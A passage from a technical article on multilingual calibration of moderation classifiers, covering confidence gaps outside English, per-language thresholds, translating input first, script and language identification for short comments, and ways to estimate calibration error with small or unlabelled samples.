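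Each row is close to a real case. Du and colleagues' averages resemble the first row, though their gap was smaller, and gpt-6-luna's results on MASSIVE are close to the second. *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* reports an example that points towards the third. A language model judged texts from Vikidia, an encyclopedia for children, and was right on 94.7% of the French texts and 88.7% of the English ones. But its average stated confidence was lower in French (7.6) than in English (8.0), on a scale that went up to 9.

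In *Does System One Transfer?*, Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a commercial decision model from TypeSafe AI, on regional languages of Indonesia. They had registered the prediction that its expected calibration error (ECE) would be higher in these languages than in Indonesian. ECE was lower on two sentiment datasets, because confidence fell by 4.0 and 2.3 points more than accuracy did, and there was no clear difference on an emotion dataset.

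However, Jev's confidence was worse at separating right from wrong answers on all three datasets. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports the same problem in a language model. In English, the model's confidence was 23.8 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but in other languages the gap averaged only 6.3 points. When confidence separates right and wrong answers this poorly, a threshold defers many right answers and still lets errors through, and dampening can't fix that.

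Confidence is not always lower outside English. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) pooled questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu, ranked them by a small model's confidence, and sent the least confident half to a larger model. Across three model families and three tests, English had the fewest questions sent on in five of the nine combinations, Bangla in three and Urdu in one.

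### The same model on another task

Yao and colleagues also ran gpt-6-luna on 300 sentence pairs from XNLI in each of 15 languages. In Urdu, coverage was 47%, against 68% in English, so confidence had fallen here too. But selective error was 29% in Urdu and 11% in English, and ECE was 19% and 9%. On MASSIVE, the same model's selective error never passed 8.1%. A discount that would waste correct answers on assistant requests is therefore justified on XNLI. (Faulty translations in XNLI may account for some of the 29%.)

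The discount would not make the Urdu scores reliable, though. At a confidence threshold of 0.98, gpt-6-luna handled only 26% of a held-out set of Urdu pairs and got 24% of those wrong. No threshold brought its selective error in Urdu down to 10%, so the only safe course is to send all the Urdu pairs to a person.

Whether a classifier is overconfident or underconfident can depend on the task, even within one language. In *TypedBench*, Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026) tested Jev on computer-generated support tickets, emails and similar texts. Jev was underconfident on every question in their main calibration test, but overconfident when asked to identify the intent behind requests that a safety filter might block. They conclude that each question needs its own calibration correction.

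Their phishing test shows the harm underconfidence can do. If a missed attack is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy is to flag any email with a phishing probability above 1/21, or 4.8%. Jev gave nearly all the legitimate emails a higher probability than that, so the policy flagged 498 of 500 emails. Dampening would make this worse, since a λ of 0.6 with a neutral point of 0.5 raises a score of 0.01 to 0.21.

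Jev also makes more mistakes in some languages when it checks other models' answers. Liu, Fan and Fu (2026), in *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?*, gave Jev proposed answers to multiple-choice questions and asked whether each was correct. In 8.25% of its judgments in low-resource languages, Jev accepted a wrong answer that it had rejected in English, compared with 1.88% in high-resource languages. Dampening towards 0.5 would not reverse any of these judgments.

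### How robust the gap is

Lower accuracy explains part of the gap in coverage. To adjust for this, Yao and colleagues recalculated each language's coverage as if 75% of its answers were right, leaving the shares of right and wrong answers that cleared the threshold unchanged. For gpt-6-luna, this reduced English's lead over Swahili from 23 points to about 18. English still led the average language by 6.9 to 9.0 points on the three models. The lower confidence may still be justified, because the two calibrated languages in the earlier example would differ by 33 points after the same adjustment.

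The gap may also arise because English is the original in MASSIVE and every other version is a translation. To test this, Yao and colleagues used 622 requests written by native speakers of 16 African languages, with human translations into English. When a model got both versions of a request right, the English translation cleared the threshold 25.0 to 33.4 percentage points more often. The 31 to 40 requests per language are enough to show the direction of the gap, but too few to set a correction for any one language.

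The question and options were always in English, which might have put the other languages at a disadvantage. Yao and colleagues had language models translate both into each user's language and repeated the test on 150 requests. The mean gap grew from 8.3 to 18.1 points on gpt-6-luna but changed by less than 3 points on the other two models, which is within the noise. In Japanese, gpt-6-luna's coverage fell from 56% to 27% while its accuracy stayed at 84%, so a dampening factor fitted with one wording of the question may be badly wrong for another.

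There is little evidence that poor translation of the options explains this. The Swahili version used *alama*, which means "mark", for "alarm", but correcting it changed coverage in Swahili by only 1.3 points, well within the noise. Across languages, translation quality had no detectable relation to the change in coverage.

A version of XLM-R fine-tuned on MASSIVE's training data in all 51 languages behaved quite differently. Its mean gap was only 1.8 points, and it handled 91% of English requests automatically. In Khmer, however, 13.9% of the answers that cleared the threshold were wrong. Calibrated scores of 0.9 or more would be wrong at most 10% of the time, so this classifier was overconfident in Khmer. Its ECE was between 9.4% and 14.0% in every language. Training on all the languages nearly closed the gap, but the classifier's scores probably do need dampening.

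### A separate threshold for each language

If 0.9 is too strict outside English, one could lower the threshold there. Yao and colleagues fitted a threshold for each language on 500 labelled requests, aiming for a selective error of 5%, and applied it to the other 500. They repeated this over 200 random splits.

| | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage in English | 58% | 81% | 87% |
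| Mean coverage in other languages | 41% | 63% | 68% |
| Mean coverage in other languages at 0.9 | 48% | 61% | 67% |

The last row is calculated from the published results for each language. On Microsoft-Decision-1 and Perplexity Decider, fitting the thresholds hardly changed average coverage outside English, so 0.9 was already about right for a 5% error target. On gpt-6-luna, 0.9 was slightly too lenient. These results are good evidence against a large discount, but they don't support raising the scores either. With equal error targets, coverage was still 17 to 19 points higher in English, because the models make more errors in other languages and so fewer of their answers can be safely accepted.

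Small samples are unreliable for setting thresholds. In an earlier set of 150 requests, gpt-6-luna's selective error in English stayed within 5% at every threshold down to 0.52. On the 1,000 requests, it was 5.1% at a threshold of 0.9. When Yao and colleagues fitted thresholds on 83 requests per language, the Norwegian threshold let through 9 errors in 58 new answers, or 15.5%.

A stricter method accepts a threshold only if a statistical test gives 90% confidence that selective error is at most 5%. Even with no errors, the test needs at least 45 answers above the threshold. With 300 labels per language, the method succeeded in 63% of attempts on Microsoft-Decision-1, 55% on Perplexity Decider and 11% on gpt-6-luna.

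Conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels meant to contain the right one 90% of the time, also gave more useful results in English. With separate calibration for each language, the sets contained the right label at least 90% of the time on average in all 51 languages. But gpt-6-luna's sets contained a single label, which a system can act on, for 56% of English requests and 5% of Javanese ones. Part of this difference is due to gpt-6-luna rounding its probabilities to two decimals.

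### Translating the input first

Yao and colleagues reduced the gap at 0.9 most effectively by translating each request into English with gpt-5.4-mini, a general language model, before classifying it.

| | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gap, original text (points) | 11.2 | 11.7 | 8.6 |
| Mean gap, translated text (points) | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Coverage in Swahili, original → translated | 36% → 58% | 41% → 72% | 48% → 76% |
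| Mean accuracy outside English, original → translated | 74% → 76% | 80% → 85% | 82% → 85% |
| English's lead at a 5% error target, original → translated (points) | 17.3 → 13.7 | 18.0 → 6.7 | 18.9 → 10.8 |

Unlike changing the threshold, translation can also correct answers, so it narrowed English's lead at the 5% target too. On gpt-6-luna, however, the other languages' coverage rose too little to distinguish from noise. Khmer still had the lowest coverage on all three models, between 45% and 60%.

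Results on MASSIVE might overstate this method's benefit, since translating a request back into English can recover the original. Ignoring case and punctuation, this happened with 18.4% of the translations, but the improvement was about the same when these were excluded. Requests written in African languages are a better test. In five of these languages, machine translation raised Microsoft-Decision-1's accuracy from 70% to 92% and its coverage from 43% to 81%. The other two models also improved, but by less.

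Translation can introduce errors that the classifier's confidence doesn't reflect. In Swahili, selective error rose from 5.8% to 7.1% on gpt-6-luna and from 4.0% to 6.1% on Perplexity Decider. One likely reason is that a mistranslated request is still fluent English, so the mistranslation does little to lower the classifier's confidence.

The quality of the translator also matters. Fadli and colleagues used a much smaller one, a version of NLLB-200 with 600 million parameters, to translate text from regional languages into Indonesian before passing it to Jev. Accuracy fell in 6 of the 13 combinations of dataset and language. It rose clearly only in Buginese, by 11.7 points, where Jev had done worst without translation. Replacing the Buginese sentences with their human-written Indonesian originals raised accuracy by 37.2 points, so the small translator achieved less than a third of the gain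 that a perfect translation could have given.

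## Detecting script, language and the amount of text

A separate threshold or dampening factor for each language only works if the system can identify the comment's language. This is usually easy for a page of text, but on a three-word comment a language identifier can be as confidently wrong as the classifier it is meant to correct. Script is much easier to detect, so it makes sense to detect it first.

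### Counting letters by script

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, also gives each character a script property such as Latin, Thai or Han. Digits, most punctuation and most emoji have the value "Common" because many scripts share them. A program can detect the script of a text in four steps:

1. Remove web addresses, markup, user names and emoji.
2. Look up the script of every remaining letter, and of every mark attached to a letter.
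3. Divide the count for each script by the total.
4. Assign the text to a script that has at least 80% of the total. Call it mixed if none does, and put texts without letters in a group of their own.

The 80% is an arbitrary choice. Here is the procedure on three short inputs:

| Input | Characters counted | Shares | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ดูนี่ ("look at this") and a link | 5 | Thai 100% | Thai |
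| お誕生日おめでとう lol | 12 | Hiragana 50%, Han 25%, Latin 25% | Mixed |
| 555 😂 | 0 | none | No letters |

If the link contains 20 Latin letters and the program doesn't remove it, the first comment is 80% Latin and ends up in the wrong group. Counting only letters would also be a mistake, because it would leave out three of the five Thai characters, which are vowel and tone marks.

Ordinary Japanese mixes Hiragana, Katakana and Han, so a program should count all three as Japanese whenever Hiragana or Katakana is present. The greeting is then 75% Japanese and 25% Latin, which is still mixed. A word-count classifier reads only the "lol", so treating this comment as half English would leave the confidence too high. A more cautious rule gives a mixed text the lowest dampening factor of any script that makes up at least a fifth of it.

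Mixed scripts within one word usually have a different cause, such as a spammer replacing Latin letters with Cyrillic ones that look identical. In *CHALIS*, Tichý and Libovický (2026) made such replacements at random in English text. The F1 score (which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1) of the language identifier OpenLID fell from nearly perfect to 0.54. Counting the scripts in each word easily detects these replacements.

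The program has nothing to count in "555". For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) built a test set of web text in 109 languages and removed short lines that held only numbers, web addresses or emoji. They also dropped every line under 10 characters because they judged that identifying its language was not a meaningful task. That rule would also drop the nine-character birthday greeting, although its Hiragana leaves little doubt that it is Japanese.

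Cleaning the text before identifying its language seems to help only a little. Cardoso and Roy (2016), in *Language Identification for Social Media*, removed addresses, user names and hashtags from tweets, and their identifier's accuracy rose from 86.7% to 87.8%. Cleaning can also remove evidence of the language. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues delete all digits, but Arabic speakers who type in Latin letters use digits for sounds that English letters don't cover. In an example from Cardoso and Roy, deleting the digit turns "la7ma" (meat) into "lama". Deleting only the digits that stand alone is safer.

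### Why script does not settle the language

A script check gets several languages wrong because they share a script with another language. CLD2 mistakes Shan for Burmese, and the GDELT Project points out that Jingpho and Rakhine also use the Burmese script and that Pontic Greek uses the Greek alphabet.

A language can be written in several scripts. *OpenLID-v3* (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier version of OpenLID had a label for Serbian in Cyrillic but none for Serbian in Latin letters, so it labelled the Latin text as Bosnian or Croatian. A manual check of one large web corpus found that half of the text labelled Bosnian was Serbian.

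Romanized text causes the worst errors. Tichý and Libovický converted text in five Cyrillic-script languages to Latin letters, and three of the four language identifiers they tested had an F1 of 0 on all five. The fourth, Google's GCLD3, reached 0.76 on Russian and 0.68 on Bulgarian, probably because it has separate labels for the romanized forms of those two languages.

A language identifier can learn to recognize romanized text if someone collects examples. Cardoso and Roy collected some, and their model recognized 90.8% of romanized Arabic and 78.9% of romanized Russian in short social-media posts. They found the Arabic examples by searching for common romanized words, so these were probably easier to recognize than most romanized Arabic.

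### How language identifiers work

Most language identifiers rely on character n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive characters. For example, the Hindi word "kaise" contains the trigrams "kai", "ais" and "ise". A naive Bayes identifier adds up the evidence from n-grams for each language, much as a naive Bayes spam filter does with words, and picks the language with the highest total.

The most widely used method today is fastText. It learns a vector for each word and each n-gram, averages the vectors in a text, and passes the average through a linear layer and a softmax to get a probability for every language. OpenLID and GlotLID, two of the main open identifiers, are fastText models that differ mostly in their training data. Like other classifiers that average their evidence, they give the most erratic scores on the shortest texts.

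A text of 200 characters has 198 trigrams. "im julia" has six, and five of them include part of a name. "Im" is also a common German word and Julia a common German name, so there is almost nothing to show that the writer meant "I'm Julia". The team behind Fin, a customer-service chatbot from the company Intercom, reports how fastText handled this and other messages in *Building a Better Language Detection Model for Fin* (2025):

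| Message | Correct language | fastText's answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| im julia | English | German | 99% |
| App store? | English | Italian | 88% |
| aap kaise ho? | Hindi | Finnish | 68% |
| how can i write a query? | English | English | 69% |
| combien coute le pass eleve | French | French | 47% |

Any threshold low enough to accept the correct answer at 69% also accepts German for "im julia" and Italian for "App store?". The team chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how common it is. It has since replaced fastText with a fine-tuned XLM-R, which raised macro-F1 from 0.80 to 0.90 on about 6,000 messages. (A language model had provided the correct labels.)

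### Accuracy by length

Two published tests break accuracy down by text length. *Language Identification via Compositional Data Analysis* (2026) covers six languages in Latin script. *What Language is This?* (Meister, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) tests fastText on Wikipedia paragraphs in 235 languages.

| Test | Characters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Six languages | Under 50 | 84.0% |
| Six languages | 50–150 | 95.6% |
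| Six languages | Over 150 | 100% |
| 235 languages | 101–150 | 90.7% |
| 235 languages | 301–500 | 96.0% |
| 235 languages | Over 1,000 | 96.3% |

The shortest band includes texts of up to 50 characters, or about eight or nine English words, so the identifier's accuracy on comments of two or three words is probably lower. Accuracy also depends on the language. In that band, it was 100% for Turkish but only 82.5% for English and 78.0% for Dutch.

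Accuracy on short text also depends on the identifier. In *Non-linear Mapping for Improved Identification of 1300+ Languages*, Brown (2014) tested five identifiers on strings of at most 65 characters in 1,366 languages. Their error rates ranged from 3.2% to 15.7%. When he reduced the influence of very common n-grams, the best error rate fell to 2.1%. That is low for so many languages, but his test strings came from the same Bible translations, Wikipedia articles and parliamentary records as the training text.

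Language identifiers do much worse on text unlike their training data. Meister and colleagues trained fastText on Wikipedia, and its macro-F1 was only 0.16 on short sentences contributed by volunteers in 201 languages. Their own method, UniLID, reached 0.42. In Ortiz Suarez and colleagues' tests, GlotLID's macro-F1 was 0.965 on clean, professionally translated sentences and 0.686 on lines from the web, even though those lines averaged more than 200 characters. A forum should therefore test an identifier on its own comments before trusting a published figure.

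Language identifiers can have the same bias towards Latin script as the classifiers they are meant to correct. UniLID matched fastText on languages in Latin script but did worse in every other script group, with an F1 of 0.68 against 0.93 in Greek script. Meister and colleagues attribute this to UniLID's vocabulary, which it learned mostly from text in Latin script.

Some short texts have no single correct language label. "Je to obrovský problém" ("it is a huge problem") is correct in both Czech and Slovak. Tichý and Libovický collected 655 such sentences, averaging six words. OpenLID labelled 91% of them Czech, while fastText labelled 62% Slovak. This may not matter much for dampening, since confusing two languages does no harm if both have the same dampening factor.

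### Input that is not language

A language identifier that only has labels for languages must assign a language to everything, including computer code and garbled characters. Fedorova and colleagues found that some languages become "trash bins" for such input. In their web corpus, one of these was Ligurian, a regional language of northwestern Italy.

OpenLID-v3 therefore has a class for input that is not language, alongside its 194 languages. Fedorova and colleagues also discard any answer with a probability below 0.5. On the forum, the new class would suit "asdfgh" or a pasted error message, but it also catches real language. OpenLID-v3 often assigned run-on and ungrammatical sentences from transcripts of parliamentary debates to this class, and many forum comments look like that. The forum should measure accuracy for "not language" comments as it does for every other group, rather than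 assume they are meaningless.

Very short text often gets cruder treatment. Unstructured's *feat: custom fallback for language detection* (2026), a code change to a document-processing library, describes the library's default rule of labeling text English if it has fewer than five words and only basic Latin characters. The romanized Hindi "Aap kaise ho?" would thus count as English and get no language correction. The change improves on this by letting developers replace the default or leave the language unspecified.

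### Calibrating the identifier

A language identifier is a classifier, so its probabilities can be miscalibrated in the same ways. *GlotLID* (2023) reports that confidence and accuracy agreed closely on the model's own test set, except at some low confidences. The examples from Fin suggest that this agreement doesn't hold for short chat messages, at least for fastText models of the same type. Meister and colleagues call one version of UniLID "calibrated", but state that they did not compare its probabilities with observed frequencies, so the name doesn't guarantee that the model is well calibrated.

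A forum can fit a temperature for the identifier on a few hundred of its own short comments, labelled by people who know the languages. If the identifier scores "im julia" as 99% German and 1% English, a temperature of 3 changes the scores to 82% and 18%. Fedorova and colleagues note that OpenLID usually gives one language a high score and all the others very small ones, so its raw output would make the alternatives look negligible.

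The other correction is for how common each language is. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which English makes up 40% of all text and a rare language makes up one millionth. A text that is 100 times as likely under the rare language as under English is still 4,000 times as likely to be in English as in the rare language.

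On a forum where 5% of comments are in the rare language and the rest are in English, the same text would have an 84% chance of being in the rare language. Other useful evidence includes a member's earlier comments and browser settings. Dent and colleagues warn that fastText and similar models can't easily use such context, and that restricting their output to a few candidate languages can make them unstable. The adjusted probabilities therefore also need checking on labelled comments.

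### Averaging the correction over languages

Once the identifier's probabilities are reasonable, there is no need to bet on its top answer. The system can average the dampening factors of the candidate languages, weighted by their probabilities:

λ̄ = P₁λ₁ + P₂λ₂ + P₃λ₃ + …

where P₁ is the probability of the first language and λ₁ is its dampening factor. With the same neutral point for every language, this gives the same result as correcting the score separately for each language and averaging the corrected scores. If the neutral points differ, one has to average the corrected scores instead. Both versions assume that a score is as reliable on texts whose language is unclear as on other texts in the same language, which may be too optimistic.

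Suppose the forum's classifier labels "aap kaise ho?" harmless with a confidence of 0.97. The identifier has a label for romanized Hindi and returns 68% Finnish, 27% romanized Hindi and 5% English. The dampening factors are 0.9, 0.4 and 1, and the neutral point is 0.5. (Apart from the 68%, these numbers are invented.)

- If the system trusts the top answer, λ is 0.9 and the score becomes 0.92. The forum approves the comment.
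- If it averages, λ is 0.68 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.77 and the score becomes 0.86, below the threshold of 0.9.
- If 30% of the forum's comments are in romanized Hindi, 50% in English and 1% in Finnish, the system can multiply each probability by that language's share and rescale the results to sum to one. Romanized Hindi rises to 72%, English to 22%, and Finnish falls to 6%. λ is then 0.56 and the score is 0.76.

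If the system knew for certain that the comment was Hindi, the score would be 0.69. (Multiplying by the shares is correct only if the identifier's training data had equal amounts of each language. Otherwise one also divides by each language's share of that data.)

A stricter alternative could use the algorithm in *Language Identification With Confidence Limits* (1999), which keeps an upper and a lower limit for each language's score and can return every language whose upper limit is above the top-scoring language's lower limit. The system could then use the lowest dampening factor among those languages, which is safer but would send more comments to a moderator.

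### Characters, words, tokens and bytes

A correction for length needs a unit, and the choice affects languages very differently. The first article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights opens with "All human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights". Here are the counts for that sentence in three languages, without punctuation:

| | English | Chinese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 62 | 17 | 63 |
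| Words, counted by spaces | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Words, counted with a dictionary | 12 | about 10 | about 13 |
| Bytes (UTF-8) | 62 | 51 | 189 |

A cut-off of 20 characters would group the Chinese sentence, 人人生而自由在尊严和权利上一律平等, with very short texts such as "ok". Counting words by spaces fails for both Chinese and Thai. Counting bytes reduces the difference between English and Chinese but makes the Thai sentence look three times as long as the English one.

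Token counts also depend on the tokenizer. GPT-2's uses 2 tokens for "happy birthday" and 14 for the Japanese greeting, while BERT's can reduce a Thai sentence to one unknown token. A token count is useful for checking how much of a text reaches the classifier but is a poor measure of how much the writer wrote.

In this example, the number of dictionary words varies least between languages. Finding words in Chinese or Thai requires a segmentation program for that language, so the system has to identify the language first. A simpler method is to scale a character cut-off using parallel text. At 17 Chinese characters to 62 English ones, a cut-off of 20 characters in English corresponds to five or six in Chinese. One sentence is too little text to establish that ratio, but the public dataset FLORES-200 has professional translations of the same sentences into about 200 languages.

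## Estimating how reliable the scores are for each group

After sorting comments into groups, such as Thai comments under 20 characters, the system needs an estimate of how far the classifier's confidence exceeds its accuracy in each group. The most trustworthy method is to have people who read the language label a sample. Without labels, developers can try to infer accuracy from the scores, translations or facts about the language. The classifier's internal layers, if accessible, provide further evidence.

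### Measuring with labels

The labels should come from a random sample of the group's traffic, not from comments that members reported, which are more often toxic than the rest. The difference for each answer is its confidence minus 1 if the answer is right, or minus 0 if it is wrong. A confidence of 0.97 gives −0.03 for a right answer and 0.97 for a wrong one. The mean of these differences is the overconfidence, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √n, where n is the number of labels.

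The standard error of accuracy alone is √(a(1 − a)/n), where a is the accuracy. It is usually slightly larger than the standard error of overconfidence, so it works for planning. At 80% accuracy:

| Labels | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7 | ±11.1 |
| 200 | 2.8 | ±5.5 |
| 500 | 1.8 | ±3.5 |
| 5,000 | 0.6 | ±1.1 |

In the study of 25 decision models, the gap for languages in non-Latin scripts averaged about 2 points. 200 labels are too few to detect a gap that small reliably, and an interval of ±2 points requires about 1,540. The 11.6-point gap on safety tasks in Swahili would be clear with 200 labels.

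The formula understates the uncertainty when nearly every answer is right. If the classifier gets 50 out of 50 one-word comments right, the formula gives a standard error of zero. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 93% to 100%.

Ten scripts with four length bands each make 40 groups, so collecting 200 labels per group means 8,000 labels. At 30 seconds each, that takes about 67 hours, and the annotators must be able to read all ten scripts between them. Even then, two of the 40 95% confidence intervals would miss the true value on average. If the groups are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one interval misses.

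One way to save labels is to start with 50 per group, or 2,000 in total, and collect more for any group that seems more than 5 points overconfident. This flags about 81% of groups that are 10 points overconfident and about 19% of calibrated groups. If it flags ten groups, 200 new labels for each bring the total to 4,000, half the original number. The final estimate for those groups should use only the new labels, because a group flagged partly by bad luck will look more overconfident in the first sample than it is.

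The shortest band often needs fewer labels than the others because people keep posting the same few comments. If ten comments such as "ok" and "lol" make up 60% of the band, ten labels cover that 60%, as long as the right label doesn't depend on the conversation. Another 50 labels on the remaining 40% give a standard error of 5.7 points for that part, which is 0.4 × 5.7, or 2.3 points, for the whole band.

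Test sets made of translations of the same sentences need more care, because a sentence that is hard in one language is often hard in the others too. Fadli and colleagues therefore resampled each sentence together with all its translations when they calculated intervals. Even with 400 test sentences in each of ten regional languages of Indonesia, their estimate that Jev was 4 points less overconfident in those languages than in Indonesian had an interval of 2 to 6 points.

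Some test sets are too small for any comparison between languages. *Improving Cross-Lingual Transfer for Sequential Sentence Classification in Research Papers* (2026) reports a macro-F1 of 88.3 on 30 Polish abstracts and 70.9 on 7 Estonian ones, and states that it does not interpret the difference.

### Why small samples inflate ECE

Expected calibration error (ECE) is a poor measure for small groups because it is biased upwards. It adds up the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so random errors in different bins never cancel.

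If a bin holds five answers from a perfectly calibrated classifier, each with a confidence of 0.8, the distance between accuracy and confidence is zero only when exactly four answers are right, which happens 41% of the time. The distance is 0.2 when three or five are right, and larger when fewer than three are. On average it is 0.13, although the true calibration error is zero.

A group with fewer labeled examples tends to have a higher expected calibration error (ECE), even when the classifier is perfectly calibrated. For a perfectly calibrated binary classifier whose confidences are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, ECE measured over ten bins will average about 14% with 50 labeled examples, 7% with 200, 4.4% with 500 and 1.4% with 5,000. A forum that used this classifier and had labeled 5,000 English posts and 200 Thai ones would therefore measure an ECE of about 1.4% in English and 7% in Thai.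 If it used ECE to decide where to dampen confidence, it would dampen the Thai scores only because it had labeled fewer Thai posts.

Resampling doesn't remove the bias and can add to it. *Beyond the Final Layer* gives an ECE of 26.8% for the language model Aya outside English, with a bootstrap interval of 26.7% to 29.1%. The estimate is almost at the bottom of the interval, as one would expect if resampling the same answers adds a second round of noise, though the paper doesn't discuss this.

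Overconfidence, reported with its interval, is a better figure because it has no such bias. However, errors in opposite directions cancel, so overconfidence is worth calculating separately for scores above the threshold, which are the ones the forum acts on. The Brier score is useful for comparing two corrections on the same items. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and the calculation needs no bins.

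Anyone who still wants to use ECE can check it by simulation. Each run marks every answer right with a probability equal to its confidence, then calculates the ECE. Repeating this 1,000 times gives the range of ECEs that a perfectly calibrated classifier would get with the same scores. If the real ECE is 8% and the simulated ones mostly lie between 4% and 10%, there is no evidence of miscalibration.

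### Labels for measuring or for training

A team with a few hundred labels could also use them to train its own classifier. Fadli and colleagues measured how many labels such a classifier needs to match Jev, which had no training examples for the task. They trained a word-count classifier on 10 to 500 labelled sentences in each regional language, and counted it as matching Jev only if the lower end of its 95% interval reached Jev's macro-F1.

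In nine of the ten languages, 500 labels were not enough for the trained classifier to beat Jev. But in Buginese, where Jev's macro-F1 was only 0.51, 25 labels were enough. This is partly because the rule is strict. In Acehnese, Toba Batak and Madurese, the trained classifier's average score at 500 labels was higher than Jev's, but its interval was too wide for the result to count.

These are the numbers of labels needed to replace a classifier, and measuring calibration takes fewer labels. A team with 200 labels in a language will usually do better to measure and correct the classifier it has. If the first 50 labels show that the classifier is as weak as Jev was in Buginese, training a new one makes more sense.

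### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled scores

Without labels, the simplest way to estimate accuracy is to use the classifier's mean confidence, but this assumes the classifier is calibrated, which is what we are trying to check. For example, Aya had a mean confidence of 77% on multiple-choice questions in 15 languages but got 49% right.

A better method is average thresholded confidence, which Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed for any classifier with labelled data from one source and unlabelled data from another. On the forum it would work like this:

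1. Take 1,000 labelled English comments that the classifier did not train on. Say it gets 900 right, an error rate of 10%.
2. Find the confidence that exactly 10% of these comments fall below, say 0.72.
3. Score 1,000 unlabelled Thai comments and count those below 0.72, say 230.
4. Estimate the error rate in Thai as 23%, and the accuracy as 77%.
5. Subtract this from the mean confidence in Thai. If that is 0.88, the estimated overconfidence is 11 points.

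The method assumes only that the share of comments scoring below 0.72 still matches the share of errors when the language changes. The comments below that threshold need not be the misclassified ones. Garg and colleagues report that the method was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. They tested it on corrupted images, re-collected datasets and new subgroups of familiar categories, which are all milder changes than a switch from English to Thai.

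The method fails for the word-count classifier that gave every Japanese comment a confidence of 0.90. All of these scores are above the 0.72 threshold, so the method estimates 100% accuracy, even if three in ten comments are toxic.

Garg's method is also likely to fail with decision models, though less severely. In Tamil, Du and colleagues' models lost 7.8 points of accuracy but only 5 points of coverage at their English thresholds. If Garg's method had used thresholds near those, it would have predicted only about two-thirds of the loss in accuracy.

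Garg and colleagues also prove that no method of this kind can work for every change in the data. Accuracy on the new data can be determined only if one's assumptions fix how likely each label is for each input. An invented example shows the problem. Of 1,000 English comments, 100 are toxic and the classifier flags 90 of them, along with 90 of the 900 harmless ones. Its accuracy is 90%, and half of the flagged comments are toxic. On Thai comments, it flags 50%. Two explanations fit:

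- A flag means the same as in English, so half of the flagged Thai comments are toxic, and nearly all the others are harmless. Accuracy is then about 74%.
- The classifier still flags 90% of toxic comments and 10% of harmless ones. Half of the Thai comments must then be toxic, and accuracy is still 90%.

The unlabelled comments are identical in both cases, so more of them wouldn't help. Distinguishing the two cases requires labels or outside knowledge of how common toxic comments are in Thai.

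### Agreement with a translation

Another approach is to translate each Thai comment into English, classify both versions and count how often the labels agree. The assumptions are that translation preserves the correct label and that the classifier makes its mistakes on the two versions independently. With two labels, if a is the accuracy on the original and b the accuracy on the translation, the versions agree when both answers are right or both are wrong:

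agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Solving for a gives

a = (agreement − (1 − b))/(2b − 1)

If b is 0.90 and the answers agree on 74% of comments, a is 0.64/0.80, or 80%.

The method's weak point is its assumption that errors on the original and the translation are independent, since the classifier can get a sarcastic comment wrong in both languages. Suppose it gets 20% of the originals and 10% of the translations wrong, and every comment it gets wrong in translation is also one it gets wrong in the original. Its labels for the two versions then agree on 90% of comments, and the formula gives an accuracy of 100% on the originals when the true figure is 80%.

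Disagreement is more informative than agreement because two different labels can't both be right. If the original and translated versions get different labels on 26% of comments, and at most 10% of the translated labels are wrong, then at least 16% of the original labels are wrong, whether or not the mistakes are independent. The method can therefore prove that a group's scores are unreliable, but not that they are reliable.

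The value of b is also hard to know. Accuracy on ordinary English comments probably overestimates it, because translation introduces errors.

### Prediction from pretraining data and distance

One can also predict a model's accuracy in a language from how much text in that language it probably saw in pretraining and how much the language differs from English. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving language models the same school maths problems in 15 languages, with 100 problem templates and 20 versions of each. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to the results, with inputs that included the number of pages in the language in Common Crawl (a large public archive of web pages), the language's distance from English on 103 grammatical features, and the size of the language model.

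To test it, they left out one language at a time and predicted its results from the other 14. The error was 3.2 points when predicting a language's average across all the models, and 6.0 points when predicting a particular model's result in that language. Using results from ten templates in the left-out language reduced the second error to 4.2 points.

An average error of 6 points is similar to the standard error from 50 labels at 80% accuracy, which is good for a method that needs no labels in the language. But some individual predictions were far off. The language features accounted for 92% of the variation between languages but only 23% of the variation in how particular models did in particular languages. Several large models did much worse in Estonian than predicted, the same problem as with mBERT in Thai and the Qwen3.8 models in Tamil.

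Maths accuracy is also quite different from classifier confidence. *Beyond the Final Layer* examined calibration itself, comparing LLaMA3's Brier scores in over 100 languages with each language's share of Common Crawl. The rank correlation was −0.59, so languages with more web text tended to have better (lower) scores, but with a lot of scatter.

Checking whether pretraining included the language at all may be more useful. *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) trained topic classifiers on mBERT's representations in one language and tested them in others. Average accuracy was 68.3% when mBERT's pretraining data included both languages, and 36.1% when it included only the training language. The second case applies to an English-trained classifier whenever it scores text in a language missing from its base model's pretraining data.

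### Confidence from intermediate layers

If the model's weights are available, one can look for better confidence scores inside it. A language model passes a text through a stack of layers, 32 in LLaMA3, and turns the last layer's vector into probabilities. *Beyond the Final Layer* proposes a method called LACE, which takes the model's answer from the last layer as usual but calculates the confidence in a different way:

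1. Apply the model's output step to the vector from every layer, and record the probability that each layer gives to the final answer.
2. On labelled questions in one language, calculate the ECE of each layer's probabilities.
3. Keep the layers with a lower ECE than the last one, and use the average of their probabilities as the confidence in that language.

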